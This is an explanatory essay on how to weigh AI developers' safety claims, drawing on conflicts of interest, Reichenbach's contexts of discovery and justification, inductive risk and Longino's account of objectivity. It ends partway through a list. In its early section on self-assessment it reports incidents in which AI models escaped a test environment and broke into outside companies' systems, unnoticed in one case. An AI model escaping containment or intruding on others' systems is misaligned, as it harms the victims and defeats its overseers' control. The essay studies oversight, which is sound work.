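# Evaluating safety claims made by AI developers: conflicts of interest and self-assessment

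## What a developer's safety claim is and where interests enter

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before a developer releases a model, its staff test whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it could act against the people who run it. The developer then publishes an account of the tests and a judgment of how much danger remains. A safety claim is a developer's public statement that a model's risk is below some level, together with whatever evidence the developer offers for it.

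The company making a safety claim gains if readers accept it, because it earns money from the released model. The company also decides which dangers to test for, how hard to test for them, what result counts as a pass and what to publish. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal committee recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, in-house experts draft the risk assessments, and the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on them.

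*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) is an opinion article supporting a US bill to license outside verifiers. It contrasts self-assessment by AI developers with aviation and medicine, where neither Boeing nor a drug company makes the final judgment on its own product. Its main evidence is two disclosures from July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic then reviewed its records and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows of these incidents only because the developers chose to disclose them. That is probably too strong for the OpenAI case, since Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity. It fits the Anthropic case well, because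 nobody had detected those break-ins when they happened.

Developers make most of their safety claims in system cards and risk reports. A system card comes out with a model and describes the tests and their results. A risk report is a written argument about how much risk a company's models pose with safeguards in place. It is looser than a safety case, a structured argument about risk that OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents as a goal still to reach. Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that only its staff use. For each danger, the report describes a threat model (a specific way a model might cause harm), then the model's capabilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk. The company must also explain whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It may redact the public version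 on legal, commercial, safety or privacy grounds, but it has committed to disclosing that each redaction exists.

### The four layers of a claim

Take an invented example. A developer announces that its new model "does not give meaningful help in building a weapon". Four layers lie under that sentence:

- Raw results: on a written planning task, twenty novices with the model score no higher than twenty novices with a search engine.
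- Method: the company chose that task, chose novices over trained chemists, gave them two hours and left the model's safeguards switched on.
- Inference to a level of risk: from those forty people the company concludes that the model gives no meaningful help to anyone likely to attempt a weapon.
- Decision: the company judges the remaining risk acceptable and releases the model.

Someone who has only the system card can see the scores the company published, but can't tell whether it also tested, say, a group of chemists and left out their results. Outsiders can repeat some tests once the model is public, but only on the released version, and developers withhold details of their weapons threat models for fear that someone will misuse them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, that public information rarely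 includes a test's exact conditions, or enough detail to judge whether its conclusions generalise and whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

Method matters because a weak test can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of policy changes that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of substantially underestimating the model's abilities was low, but a reader who saw only the scores would have had no reason to suspect an underestimate.

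A company can also miss a gap in its own method. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed at the time of its February risk report from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company had discovered that its filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access. Anthropic searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. The staff who wrote the February report had not considered those platforms a possible source of risk, and no outside reader could have corrected them. Nothing in the account suggests a motive. It looks like an ordinary oversight, and the company published the correction itself.

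Outsiders can check the inference more easily than the other layers, because much of it is written argument. A chemist, for example, can question what results from forty novices with two hours show about a trained team with a year, without any access to the company. In its February report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from AI models automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. The conclusion could still be true even if the argument for it fails.

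Every such inference also depends on a threshold that the company sets, such as how much help counts as "meaningful". Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. Since May 2026 it has covered models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, which Anthropic says better fits the threat it has in mind. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August report acknowledges that its models may significantly help such people but places them below the new threshold. The same test results could therefore fall above or below the threshold, depending on which wording was in force. Outsiders can see this change because Anthropic publishes each version of its policy. Some of the judgments are hard to make precisely even for the company. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out another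 of its thresholds, for automated AI research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Readers can mistake a developer's rating of one risk for a rating of another. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests found its latest models more open to harmful misuse in certain computer-use settings, including instances of small-scale support for chemical weapons work, and that the company called the risk low but not negligible. That rating concerned harm that models might do largely on their own, without a malicious user, so it does not cover the misuse result.

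The decision to release a model depends on more than risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had earlier ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk", had left open the possibility of releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. A reader may accept the developer's estimate of the danger and still reject a release on those terms. Readers see the release and whatever reasons the company gives. The internal discussion mostly stays private, though a critique that Anthropic published in its August report mentions that senior people at the company had argued both for and against raising one of the risk ratings.

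### What a conflict of interest is

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for physicians and biomedical researchers, gives a widely used definition of a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances in which a secondary interest might unduly influence judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the professional role, such as patients' welfare or sound research. Secondary interests include money, advancement, recognition and favours to friends. Most are legitimate and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision.

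On this definition, a developer can have a conflict of interest even if nobody ever does anything wrong. Saying that it has one describes its situation without judging the honesty of its staff. The National Academies add that influence can affect people without their noticing, so a tester's sincere assurance that money played no part is weak evidence that it didn't.

People in this position often answer that others should judge their work and ignore their interests. The National Academies reply that most people who depend on a professional decision cannot judge it, that experts who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done, and that many decisions are close calls, with plausible reasons for several choices. In AI, this reply is strong for unpublished results and undescribed methods, but much weaker for an inference that the developer has printed in full.

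The concept borrowed from medicine does not fit AI developers exactly. Doctors agree to put patients first when they enter the profession, while a company also answers to its investors, and AI testing has no licensing body like medicine's. Still, developers have taken on a similar duty in their own policies. Anthropic, for example, says it aims to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs for the world at large.

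A company with a conflict of interest can also reach a conclusion that goes against its interests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that in September 2026 the company placed its model Astra at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had put there, and accepted that this called for stronger safeguards. This is only weak evidence that self-assessments don't always favor the developer, because announcing that a model can find and exploit unknown security flaws across well-protected systems is also a kind of advertisement.

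### The interests in play

Revenue is the most obvious interest, since a failed test can delay a product or stop its release. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a product launches on schedule. Anthropic concedes in its policy that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

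Competition gives developers more to lose from delay, and it has changed what they promise. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other companies did. The current version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers pause, the least careful ones set the pace. This may well be right, but it is also a convenient argument for a company competing with rivals.

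AI companies commonly pay employees partly in shares, so the people who run safety tests may have a personal financial stake in the results. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports exclude anyone who has a financial interest in the company or whose superiors have one. The company's own employees, who write the reports, would all be excluded under these rules.

A company that cares about its reputation wants to look careful, which favours reassuring reports, but it also fears the embarrassment of publishing one that turns out to be false. That fear is stronger when outsiders are more likely to find the error.

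Belief in the company's mission is harder to classify. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included a section on the benefits of its operation as a frontier company. If staff believe that the world is safer with their company at the frontier, then a release that keeps it there looks like a gain for safety, and so appears to serve the primary interest as well as the secondary ones. This belief can bias judgment even without greed. Scholars of research ethics disagree about whether to treat convictions as conflicts of interest, partly because discussing convictions can draw attention away from money. The National Academies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than other interests, though not necessarily more corrupting.

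### Who does the assessing

In a self-assessment, the company that built the system designs the tests, runs them and interprets the results. Most of what appears in a system card is self-assessment. An external review is an outside body's critique of the developer's own report. In METR's review of the February risk report, for example, Anthropic shared non-public material with the reviewers, but they were examining Anthropic's own case. In an independent assessment, the outside body gathers evidence itself and reaches its own conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot independent assessment of misalignment risk (the risk that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend) from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some outsiders now work as embedded evaluators, with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first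 phase of embedded assessments* describes this arrangement.

Some cases are borderline. For its August 2026 report, Anthropic gave an instance of its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it critique the draft. The output began with a disclosure, "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models", and included the criticism that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticisms. This was still self-assessment, because the company had built the reviewer and chosen what it could read.

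Brundage and colleagues describe a difficulty common to all these arrangements. A company's statements draw on inside knowledge but are less credible because of its conflict of interest, while outsiders may have no conflict but too little access to judge the risk. Developers control much of that access. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a risk report covers models past its threshold for automated AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers could not assess the conclusion. Anthropic decides whether a model has passed that threshold. In April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, gained the power to request a review, but it did not use that power for the August report.

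### Three positions and four questions

People who accept all of this still disagree about how a reader should treat a developer's claim. Some hold that a claim's origin has no bearing on whether the evidence justifies it, a view that draws on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how an idea arises and what supports it. Others hold that the developer's situation shapes the evidence itself, through choices about what to test, how to test it and what to publish, so a reader cannot weigh the evidence without considering its origin. Others take an intermediate view, that a claim's origin is evidence about the claim to the extent that the reader cannot check the claim directly.

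Much of the disagreement depends on four questions of fact. The first is whether a financial stake changes findings in fields where researchers have been able to measure its effect. If it rarely does, there is little basis for suspicion of developers. The second is whether the evidence that frontier developers publish supports their conclusions. If it does, and nothing important is missing, readers can often judge a claim without considering who made it. The third is whether outside evaluators are independent and whether developers act on what they find. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about both the science and the field's independence. The fourth is whether disclosing interests or evidence helps readers tell sound claims from unsound ones.

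## The view that the origin of a claim does not bear on its justification

Philosophers who think that a claim's origin has no bearing on its justification usually start from a distinction drawn by Reichenbach (1938). *Experience and Prediction* separates what epistemology, the theory of knowledge, should study from what it should leave to sociology and psychology.

Reichenbach distinguished the internal relations of a field of knowledge, which are part of its content, from its external relations, which epistemology can ignore. In his example, a sociologist might report that astronomers build observatories to watch the stars, and that astronomers are often musical and mostly middle-class. The link between telescopes and stars is internal to astronomy, while the music and the social class are external. Reichenbach admitted that the line is not sharp, but it is easy to apply to AI testing.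 The link between a test score and a conclusion about risk is internal, and the tester's shares in the company are external.

Psychology took longer to separate from epistemology, because both deal with thinking. Reichenbach argued that real thinking consists of "vague and fluctuating processes" that skip steps and rarely follow logic, so no theory of knowledge could be both logically complete and true to them. Epistemologists instead work with what Reichenbach, borrowing a term from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, called a rational reconstruction, an orderly chain of steps from the thinker's starting point to the conclusion that stands in for the actual thinking. Reichenbach compared it to a mathematician's published proof, which often looks nothing like the way the mathematician found it. Reichenbach assigned the finding to the context of discovery and the orderly presentation to the context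 of justification, and concluded that epistemology deals only with the latter.

Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, points out that for Reichenbach, a reconstruction of an argument has to keep any logical mistakes in the original, which are easier to see once the steps are in order. Judging the argument is a separate step, which Reichenbach called the critical task of epistemology. METR did something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found the written argument too weak for its conclusion, a criticism that does not depend on what Anthropic wanted to be true.

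### Frege, Popper and Hempel

The idea of separating discovery from justification is older than its name. In the 1880s the German logician Gottlob Frege attacked psychologism, the view that the laws of logic describe how people think. Frege argued that these laws concern what follows from what, and would hold even if everybody reasoned badly. Howard notes in *Lost Wanderers in the Forest of Knowledge* that this separation had long been central to debates about psychologism before Reichenbach gave it its best-known form.

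Karl Popper used this view in 1934 to define the subject of his book on scientific method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Popper thought that how someone arrives at a new idea might interest psychologists but was irrelevant to the logical analysis of science. The logician asks whether anyone can test the idea and whether it contradicts other statements. Popper was also rejecting the older view, held by Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton among others, that a theory was justified by the procedure that produced it, such as careful steps from observations. He called this "proof by pedigree", a phrase Aufrecht (2010) cites in *Values in Science*.

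Pedigree arguments can also favor a developer, as when a company calls its model safe because it went through the company's safety framework. A follower of Popper would give this argument no more weight than the complaint that the company has something to sell, and would ask what the tests found.

Many students now learn this view in the form given by the philosopher of science Carl Hempel. In *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966), Hempel wrote that scientists may invent hypotheses in any way they like but should accept them only after critical testing. On this account, that testing keeps science objective, regardless of where the hypotheses came from.

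### The genetic fallacy and the circumstantial ad hominem

Someone who accepts or rejects a claim merely because of where it came from commits the genetic fallacy. For example, Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate in physics, dismissed Einstein's special theory of relativity as "Jewish science", as JTA describes. Einstein's ancestry had no bearing on whether the theory's predictions were right.

Johannes Kepler's astronomy shows why it is a mistake to judge a claim by its origin, even when the origin is strange. According to Aufrecht, a kind of sun worship inspired Kepler to put the sun at the centre of the planets' motions, and he then laboured to work out the shape of the orbits. Hardly anyone would now accept reverence for the sun as a reason to believe anything about planets. But astronomers could compare elliptical orbits with the recorded positions of Mars, and the ellipses fitted. Kepler's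 sun worship explains why he pursued the idea, but it has no bearing on how well the orbits fit the observations.

A closely related fallacy is the circumstantial ad hominem, which is the rejection of a person's argument because their circumstances, such as a job or an investment, give them a reason to want the conclusion. A critic commits it by dismissing a risk report because its authors own shares in the company. They may well own shares, but that does not show that any step of the report's argument is wrong.

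### Several distinctions under one name

Reichenbach introduced the two contexts in passing, and later philosophers used the words for different things. Paul Hoyningen-Huene sorted out the uses in a 1987 paper and found seven. In Aufrecht's list, they separate:

- an earlier stage of research from a later one;
- factual processes from normative ones;
- empirical considerations from logical ones;
- history, psychology and sociology from philosophy;
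- one type of question from another;
- influences outside science from influences inside it;
- a descriptive perspective on science from a normative one.

Several versions of the distinction between discovery and justification are easy to attack because they depend on how research proceeds. Scientists usually start justifying a discovery before they have finished making it. The philosopher Theodore Arabatzis, for instance, argues that investigators of unobservable things like the electron had to justify their results along the way, and that each justification suggested the next experiment. The division between academic fields has also weakened, since philosophers now study discovery and use psychology to do it.

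Hoyningen-Huene thinks the last version is the core of the distinction and that nobody has ever attacked it. It has lasted because it requires so few assumptions. How someone came to accept a claim is a different question from whether the claim is justified, however untidy research turns out to be. Aufrecht agrees that this version is useful but denies that it was Reichenbach's. Reichenbach's context of justification contains the reconstructed argument, which is mainly descriptive, and the argument is evaluated afterwards.

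In its most defensible version, the view is only that how a claim arose and whether it is justified are different questions. This is too weak to show that someone deciding whether to believe a developer can ignore a claim's origin. "What time is it?" and "Where is the sun?" are different questions too, but people can still tell the time by the sun. Schiemann points out in *Criticizing a Difference of Contexts* that the older distinction between genesis and validity, which Reichenbach inherited, does not rule out answering a question about validity by referring to how a claim arose. Concluding that origin has no bearing on justification requires a further premise, most naturally that the reader already has the evidence. Someone with an accurate clock learns nothing more about the time by looking at the sun, which statisticians would describe by saying that the clock screens off the sun.

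### Siegel's defence

Some philosophers rejected the separation. In 1969, the American philosopher W.V.O. Quine proposed to "naturalize" epistemology, that is, to study knowledge with the methods of natural science. *Siegel on Naturalized Epistemology and Natural Science* (1983) quotes a passage in which Quine describes epistemology as a chapter of psychology. He adds that psychology is itself something we build from our experience, so each field contains the other. If Quine is right, facts about how people form beliefs belong to the study of knowledge, and Reichenbach had no good reason to assign them to another field.

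Siegel (1980), in *Justification, Discovery and the Naturalizing of Epistemology*, defended the distinction between discovery and justification against Quine's followers as well as its direct critics. *La distinction du contexte de découverte et du contexte de justification* (Dupuis-Mc Donald, 2017) summarizes the argument as follows: a statement is true or false whatever its psychological origin. If a chemist first thinks of a structure in a dream or a hallucination, that does not affect whether the structure is credible. Siegel added that standards of justification can influence discovery, because a scientist can keep them in mind while looking for an idea. But whatever bears on an idea's justification does so independently of any part it played in the discovery.

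Siegel's side seems right about the standards themselves. Suppose psychologists found that testers who work for AI companies rate models as safer than outside testers do. To call this difference a bias in the company's testers, they would also need to know which group was nearer the truth, and they could not learn that from a description of how each group thinks. In *The Epistemology of "Epistemology Naturalized"*, Roth (1999), who defends Quine, describes the same difficulty as a dilemma in which naturalists seem either to use science to justify science or to derive rules for good reasoning from facts about how people actually reason.

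A milder kind of naturalism, which Roth associates with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, leaves the standards to philosophy and uses psychology to find out which ways of forming beliefs meet them. Siegel's dream example does not count against this view. Dreams are a poor guide to chemistry, so someone who knew only that a structure came from a dream would have little reason to believe in it, but the dream stops mattering once the structure has passed its tests.

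### Justification in public

Reichenbach wrote *Experience and Prediction* while in exile from Nazism in Turkey, for readers in America, where he hoped to move. Howard argues that its unnamed target was Otto Neurath, an economist and sociologist on the left of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists. Neurath thought that evidence and logic often can't decide between theories, that people then choose partly on political grounds, and that they should do so openly. Reichenbach replied that the amount of free choice in science had been "highly exaggerated", because one decision usually settles many others. On Howard's reading, Reichenbach's distinction between discovery and justification excluded questions about political values from the philosophy of science.

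In *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, Richardson finds a political purpose in the distinction between discovery and justification. Reichenbach wanted scientists to be free to adopt ideas for any reason, but he also wanted a check on that freedom. He called the check "control", which Richardson traces to the German *kontrollieren*, to inspect or verify, as in a control group. Discovery can be private, but justification needs a public whose members speak the same language and can test each other's claims. Richardson rightly calls the textual evidence for this "more suggestive than probative", since much of it rests on Reichenbach's choice of words. But the reading fits how Reichenbach introduced the two contexts, by comparing justification to what a mathematician publishes.

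If Richardson is right, a company that withholds its evidence cannot appeal to Reichenbach to dismiss questions about its motives, because it has not yet given critics an argument they could inspect without considering those motives.

### The case for ignoring the developer's name

The invented company compared twenty novices using its model with twenty using a search engine. Suppose it publishes all forty scores, the task, its recruitment method, the scoring code, the safeguard settings and its reasons for extending the results from novices to real attackers. A reader can then recompute the averages, object that two hours was too short, or argue that novices were the wrong people to test. These objections would be just as strong if a university had published the same material, so knowing who published it adds nothing to the assessment.

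Defenders of the view can also argue that discounting claims by source does harm. It lets critics skip the argument by pointing to a company's interest in the result, which doesn't show anyone whether two hours was long enough. Discounting also falls hardest on the people who know most. Anthropic's own staff, for example, found that its biological weapons filters were off on some platforms. And it weakens a company's incentive to publish, because the company gains nothing from readers who mark down its claims by the same amount however much it publishes.

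Sources other than companies also have interests. Outside evaluators may want further contracts, and campaigners may want attention. A reader who discounted everyone with something to gain would have few sources left.

These are good arguments against discounting all of a company's claims by the same amount. They are much weaker against a reader who examines whatever the company has published and is suspicious only about the rest. Even the argument from incentives supports this approach, because a company can then reduce the suspicion by publishing more.

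### Why the view requires full publication

If the printed steps of a mathematical proof are valid, nothing the author left out of the paper can change that. Safety arguments, however, are inductive, so their evidence makes the conclusion likely but does not guarantee it. Schiemann explains in *Inductive Justification and Discovery* that Reichenbach thought all scientific inference was inductive. An additional fact can defeat an inductive argument even when the original evidence is correct. If the invented company had also tested twenty trained chemists, and they had done far better with the model than without it, the forty novices' scores would still be correct, but the conclusion that the model gives no meaningful help would be wrong.

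Under Carnap's requirement of total evidence, a person should judge a hypothesis by everything relevant that they know. The company knows about the chemists and the reader does not. So a reader can safely ignore who is making a claim only if the company has published everything it knows that bears on it, including tests it abandoned, results it disliked, the prompts and code, the exact version of the model and the reasons for its threshold. System cards usually contain far less. To be consistent, someone who tells critics to judge the evidence and ignore the source should be among those pressing developers hardest for their data.

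Defenders of this view would not have to ask for everything in the company's files. They could ignore an internal message that reads "we need this model to pass," because it is part of the history of the claim. But a message that reads "the task was too easy" is evidence about the test and belongs in the report.

Some of a claim's history may matter even when the company publishes everything. The historian of science Friedrich Steinle, whose argument Aufrecht discusses, thinks that people can separate a claim's justification from its genesis only while they take the underlying concepts for granted. In AI safety the concepts are still changing. Since Anthropic reworded its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, whether a low rating is justified has depended partly on whether the new wording was a good choice. Defenders of the view can reply that the wording can also be judged apart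 from its origin, because Anthropic's motive for the change doesn't determine whether the new wording picks out the dangerous models better than the old one did. The reply seems correct, but a reader who had only the current wording would not know to make that comparison. According to social accounts of science such as Helen Longino's, a whole community can similarly fail to notice background assumptions that its members share.

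Full publication is often impossible because the details of a weapons test could be misused. Companies can show a few people more than they publish, as Anthropic did with METR. Readers may then have different grounds for believing the same claim. METR's reviewers could check some of the evidence themselves, while someone who reads only the review relies on METR's account of it.

### Claims taken on trust

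In court, nobody objects that a lawyer takes money from one side, because the jury can follow the lawyer's argument and judge whether it is sound. But if a witness to an accident has taken money from one side, the jury will want to know, because it is relying on the witness for something it did not see.

The fallacies of origin are mistakes in judging arguments like the lawyer's. When a claim rests on someone's word, it is reasonable to consider that person's interests when deciding whether to believe them. Reichenbach's defenders can accept this without giving up anything important, because a rational reconstruction shows whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether a premise is true when the only ground for it is the company's word.

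Readers have to take much of what developers claim on trust. Even with a complete table of scores, they must trust that forty people took the test and that nobody altered the numbers, at least until someone else repeats it. When Anthropic says that it searched the transcripts from its unfiltered platforms and found no clearly concerning misuse, a reader without the transcripts has no argument to examine, so it is not a fallacy to ask what Anthropic stood to lose by finding such misuse.

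## The view that a developer's position shapes the evidence itself

On the view that interests affect how claims are justified, a developer's position can influence the choices that produce its evidence. Even if nobody lies and the results are accurate and complete, they may be more reassuring than those a disinterested tester would have produced. Judging a safety claim purely by its evidence doesn't account for this influence, because it takes the evidence as given.

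### Testing as part of discovery

Arabatzis (2006), in *On the inextricability of the context of discovery*, argues that Reichenbach's two contexts are "inextricably linked". He disputes the picture in which a scientist first has an idea and then tests it, which would make the contexts easiest to separate. As Aufrecht explains, Arabatzis treats "discovery" as a success term, which people apply only to things they have good reason to think real. Nobody says that chemists discovered phlogiston, the substance they once thought escaped from burning things. Saying that physicists discovered the electron therefore implies that they had justified their belief in it.

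Similarly, a developer's statement that it "found no dangerous capabilities" is reassuring only if the tests could have found them. Even this short report of what happened therefore depends on a judgment about the quality of the tests.

Aufrecht is only partly persuaded. Philosophers who separate the contexts often use "discovery" to mean thinking up an idea, and Arabatzis concedes that we can still distinguish how a hypothesis first arose from the final form of its justification. Leplin (2020), in *The Bearing of Discovery on Justification*, assigns even the scrutiny and approval of ideas to the context of discovery, because epistemology is concerned only with whether an idea deserves approval. By this standard, an account of how a company tested and approved its model is still only history. That seems right, but the company chose the tests, and whether the model deserved approval depends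 on what those tests could show.

Aufrecht also discusses an argument by the philosopher Kathleen Okruhlik that doesn't depend on the meaning of "discovery". Scientists choose between the theories they have, so a fair comparison can only find the best of those theories. Okruhlik's example is research on why people differ in spatial ability. Proposed causes included hormones before birth and the degree to which the two halves of the brain divide their labour. All the proposals assumed that men have better spatial ability and that the cause is biological. Comparing these theories, however carefully, could not correct the assumptions they shared.

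The same can happen with a list of threat models. Anthropic's biological weapons filters were missing on platforms that its staff had not thought to list, so assessing the listed dangers more carefully would not have revealed the gap. A company could also overlook a danger because thinking about it would be inconvenient, and its report would look much the same.

### Inductive risk and the cost of a mistake

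Evidence never makes a hypothesis about risk certain, so whoever accepts one has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. According to Ohnesorge's *The Limits of Conventional Justification*, Douglas holds that researchers also weigh the consequences of error when they set a level of statistical significance, describe ambiguous evidence and interpret their results.

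Whether to release a model depends partly on how the possible benefit compares with the possible harm. Suppose releasing a safe model brings a benefit B, releasing a dangerous one does harm H, and holding the model back brings neither. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected value of releasing it is (1 − p)B − pH, which is positive when p is below B/(B + H).

Let B be 10 for both the company and the public. If the company would bear 40 units of harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, its cutoff is 10/50, or 20%. If the public would bear 990 units, its cutoff is 10/1,000, or 1%. Suppose both study the same data and agree that p is 5%. Releasing the model then has an expected value of 7.5 units for the company and −40 for the public, so the company releases it even though the public would not.

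So far the two disagree only about the decision. The company could publish its figure of 5% and let everyone else apply their own cutoff. The philosopher Gregor Betz has defended this kind of answer to Rudner and Douglas. In Ohnesorge's summary, Betz argues that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, or what it depends on, without accepting or rejecting it outright, and let others weigh the consequences.

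This would be a large improvement on simply stating that a model is safe, but it is difficult to do well. Betz's example was the guidance on uncertainty from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. Critics objected that its confidence scales were too coarse to convey the risks of error. The panel also had to decide which studies to count. Its fourth report made no prediction about the melting of West Antarctic ice because the panel had excluded a study that had not yet been peer reviewed. Risk ratings for AI models are also too coarse. Unless a company attaches a number to the word "low", readers can't tell whether it means 5% or 0.5%, which lie on opposite sides of the public's cutoff.

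The company's stakes can also affect which tests it has reason to run. Suppose a further test would flag 90% of dangerous models but also 20% of safe ones. Among 1,000 models like this one, 50 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 45 of them along with 190 of the 950 safe ones. A flagged model would therefore have a 19% chance of being dangerous. That is below the company's cutoff of 20%, so the company would release the model whatever the result and has no reason to pay for the test. The public's decision would depend on the result, because a model that passed would have a 0.7% chance of being dangerous, which is below the public's cutoff of 1%, while a flagged model would be far above it.

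In this example, the company's interests determined what evidence exists, even though the company reasoned correctly and reported its estimate honestly. Real companies don't consider only their own losses, and many of their staff care a great deal about harm to others. But the closer a company comes to considering only its own losses, the less evidence it will gather about dangers that fall mainly on other people.

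Isaac Levi objected in 1962 that someone who only wants the truth should use one fixed standard of evidence for accepting or rejecting any claim. Ohnesorge replies that scientists look for truths that matter to some further aim, and that those aims can conflict. Levi's proposal is especially unsuited to safety claims, because people want such claims to help them decide whether to release a model.

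Sikorski (2024), in *Values, Bias and Replicability*, raises a more serious objection. If considerations other than truth may properly influence how scientists justify their hypotheses, then some practices that people now condemn, including bias in favor of funders, would count as legitimate. A company could say that it had weighed the consequences of error, as Rudner and Douglas recommend, and had judged false alarms to be very harmful.

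### Bias as a breach of shared standards

The philosopher Torsten Wilholt discussed this problem in *Bias and values in scientific research* (2009), using examples from biomedical research. Many government-funded studies found that bisphenol A, an estrogen-like chemical used in plastics, was harmful. Industry-funded experiments found no harm, but they repeatedly used a strain of rats known to be insensitive to estrogen. In a study of vinyl chloride, another chemical used in plastics, the epidemiologist Richard Doll left brain cancers out of the calculation of death rates, on the grounds that nobody had independently confirmed a link between the chemical and brain cancer. The Chemical Manufacturers' Association funded that study.

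Ohnesorge explains that both choices could be defended in terms of inductive risk. The plastics were useful, so restricting them because of a false alarm would have been costly. Toxicologists nevertheless treated both cases as failures of research, and Wilholt wanted to explain why they were right.

In *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness*, Wilholt (2015) argues that there is usually no "most reliable" method for researchers to use. If all 80 million people in Germany, of whom about 40,000 carry HIV, took a rapid test, it would find virtually all the carriers but also give a positive result to 239,880 healthy people, so it would be right 99.70% of the time. A fake test that always came out negative would be wrong only about the 40,000 carriers, so it would be right 99.95% of the time, yet it would be useless. If dangerous AI models are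 rare, a company that calls every model safe will have an excellent record for the same reason.

Wilholt says that people want a method to produce reliable positive results, reliable negative results, and a good number of definite results for the effort. Improving one of these usually makes another worse, and the best balance depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Researchers therefore settle on shared conventions so that they can rely on each other's results without renegotiating the balance. On this account, researchers are biased when they break an explicit or implicit convention of their field to make their preferred result more likely. This at least partly answers Sikorski's objection, because a funder's preferences do not entitle a researcher to depart from standards that everyone else relies on.

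Conventions leave some choices open. In *Epistemic Trust in Science* (2013), Wilholt adds that trusting people for information ideally includes relying on them to have the right attitude towards the possible consequences of their work. Readers who accept a developer's risk rating are relying on its testers to have cared enough about harm to outsiders when they made choices that no rule covered.

Testers of frontier models have to make many such choices, because each developer writes its own safety framework and sets its own thresholds. This limits the usefulness of Wilholt's definition. For example, if the field has no convention about how many attempts to give a model at a dangerous task, a company that picks a conveniently small number has not violated any convention.

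Conventions themselves can also favor industry. Ohnesorge's example is the first phase of drug trials, in which companies test for harm. By one estimate, about 95% of the results stay unpublished, so a company that withholds its own results is following normal practice. Yet publishing the results would help researchers detect harmful drugs without making it harder to detect useful ones. Ohnesorge concludes that conventions should be accepted only provisionally, until researchers can compare how well they work. Physicists did this with thermometers. At first they had no evidence about whether mercury, air or alcohol made the best standard, but they later tested the substances against each other.

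The conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance can favor an AI developer, because it guards against false alarms when the public may care much more about missed dangers. Suppose that six of twenty novices using a model succeed at a weapons-planning task, compared with two of twenty using a search engine. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 24% of the time. The company could therefore correctly report "no statistically significant difference", even though the model's users succeeded three times as often.

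### Longino's account of objectivity

Flawed conventions last longest when nobody with a different point of view can challenge them. The encyclopedia entry *Scientific Objectivity* describes the usual idea of objectivity as freedom from influences such as personal interests and value judgments. The philosopher Helen Longino argues that objectivity depends on how a community handles criticism.

Longino's *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* starts from the gap between data and hypotheses. The data might be correlations, while the hypothesis is about causes. Researchers need background assumptions to connect the two, so the same data can support different hypotheses in different contexts. In the invented weapons study, someone has to assume that the novices' scores are evidence about likely attackers. An employee who hopes to see the model released may find this assumption natural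 and never notice making it.

Longino thinks that criticism from people with other points of view can limit the effect of such preferences, provided that the community meets four conditions:

- It has publicly recognized forums in which people can criticize evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
- It takes up the criticism, so that its beliefs change over time in response.
- It has publicly recognized standards for evaluating theories and practices, to which critics can appeal and which they can also criticize.
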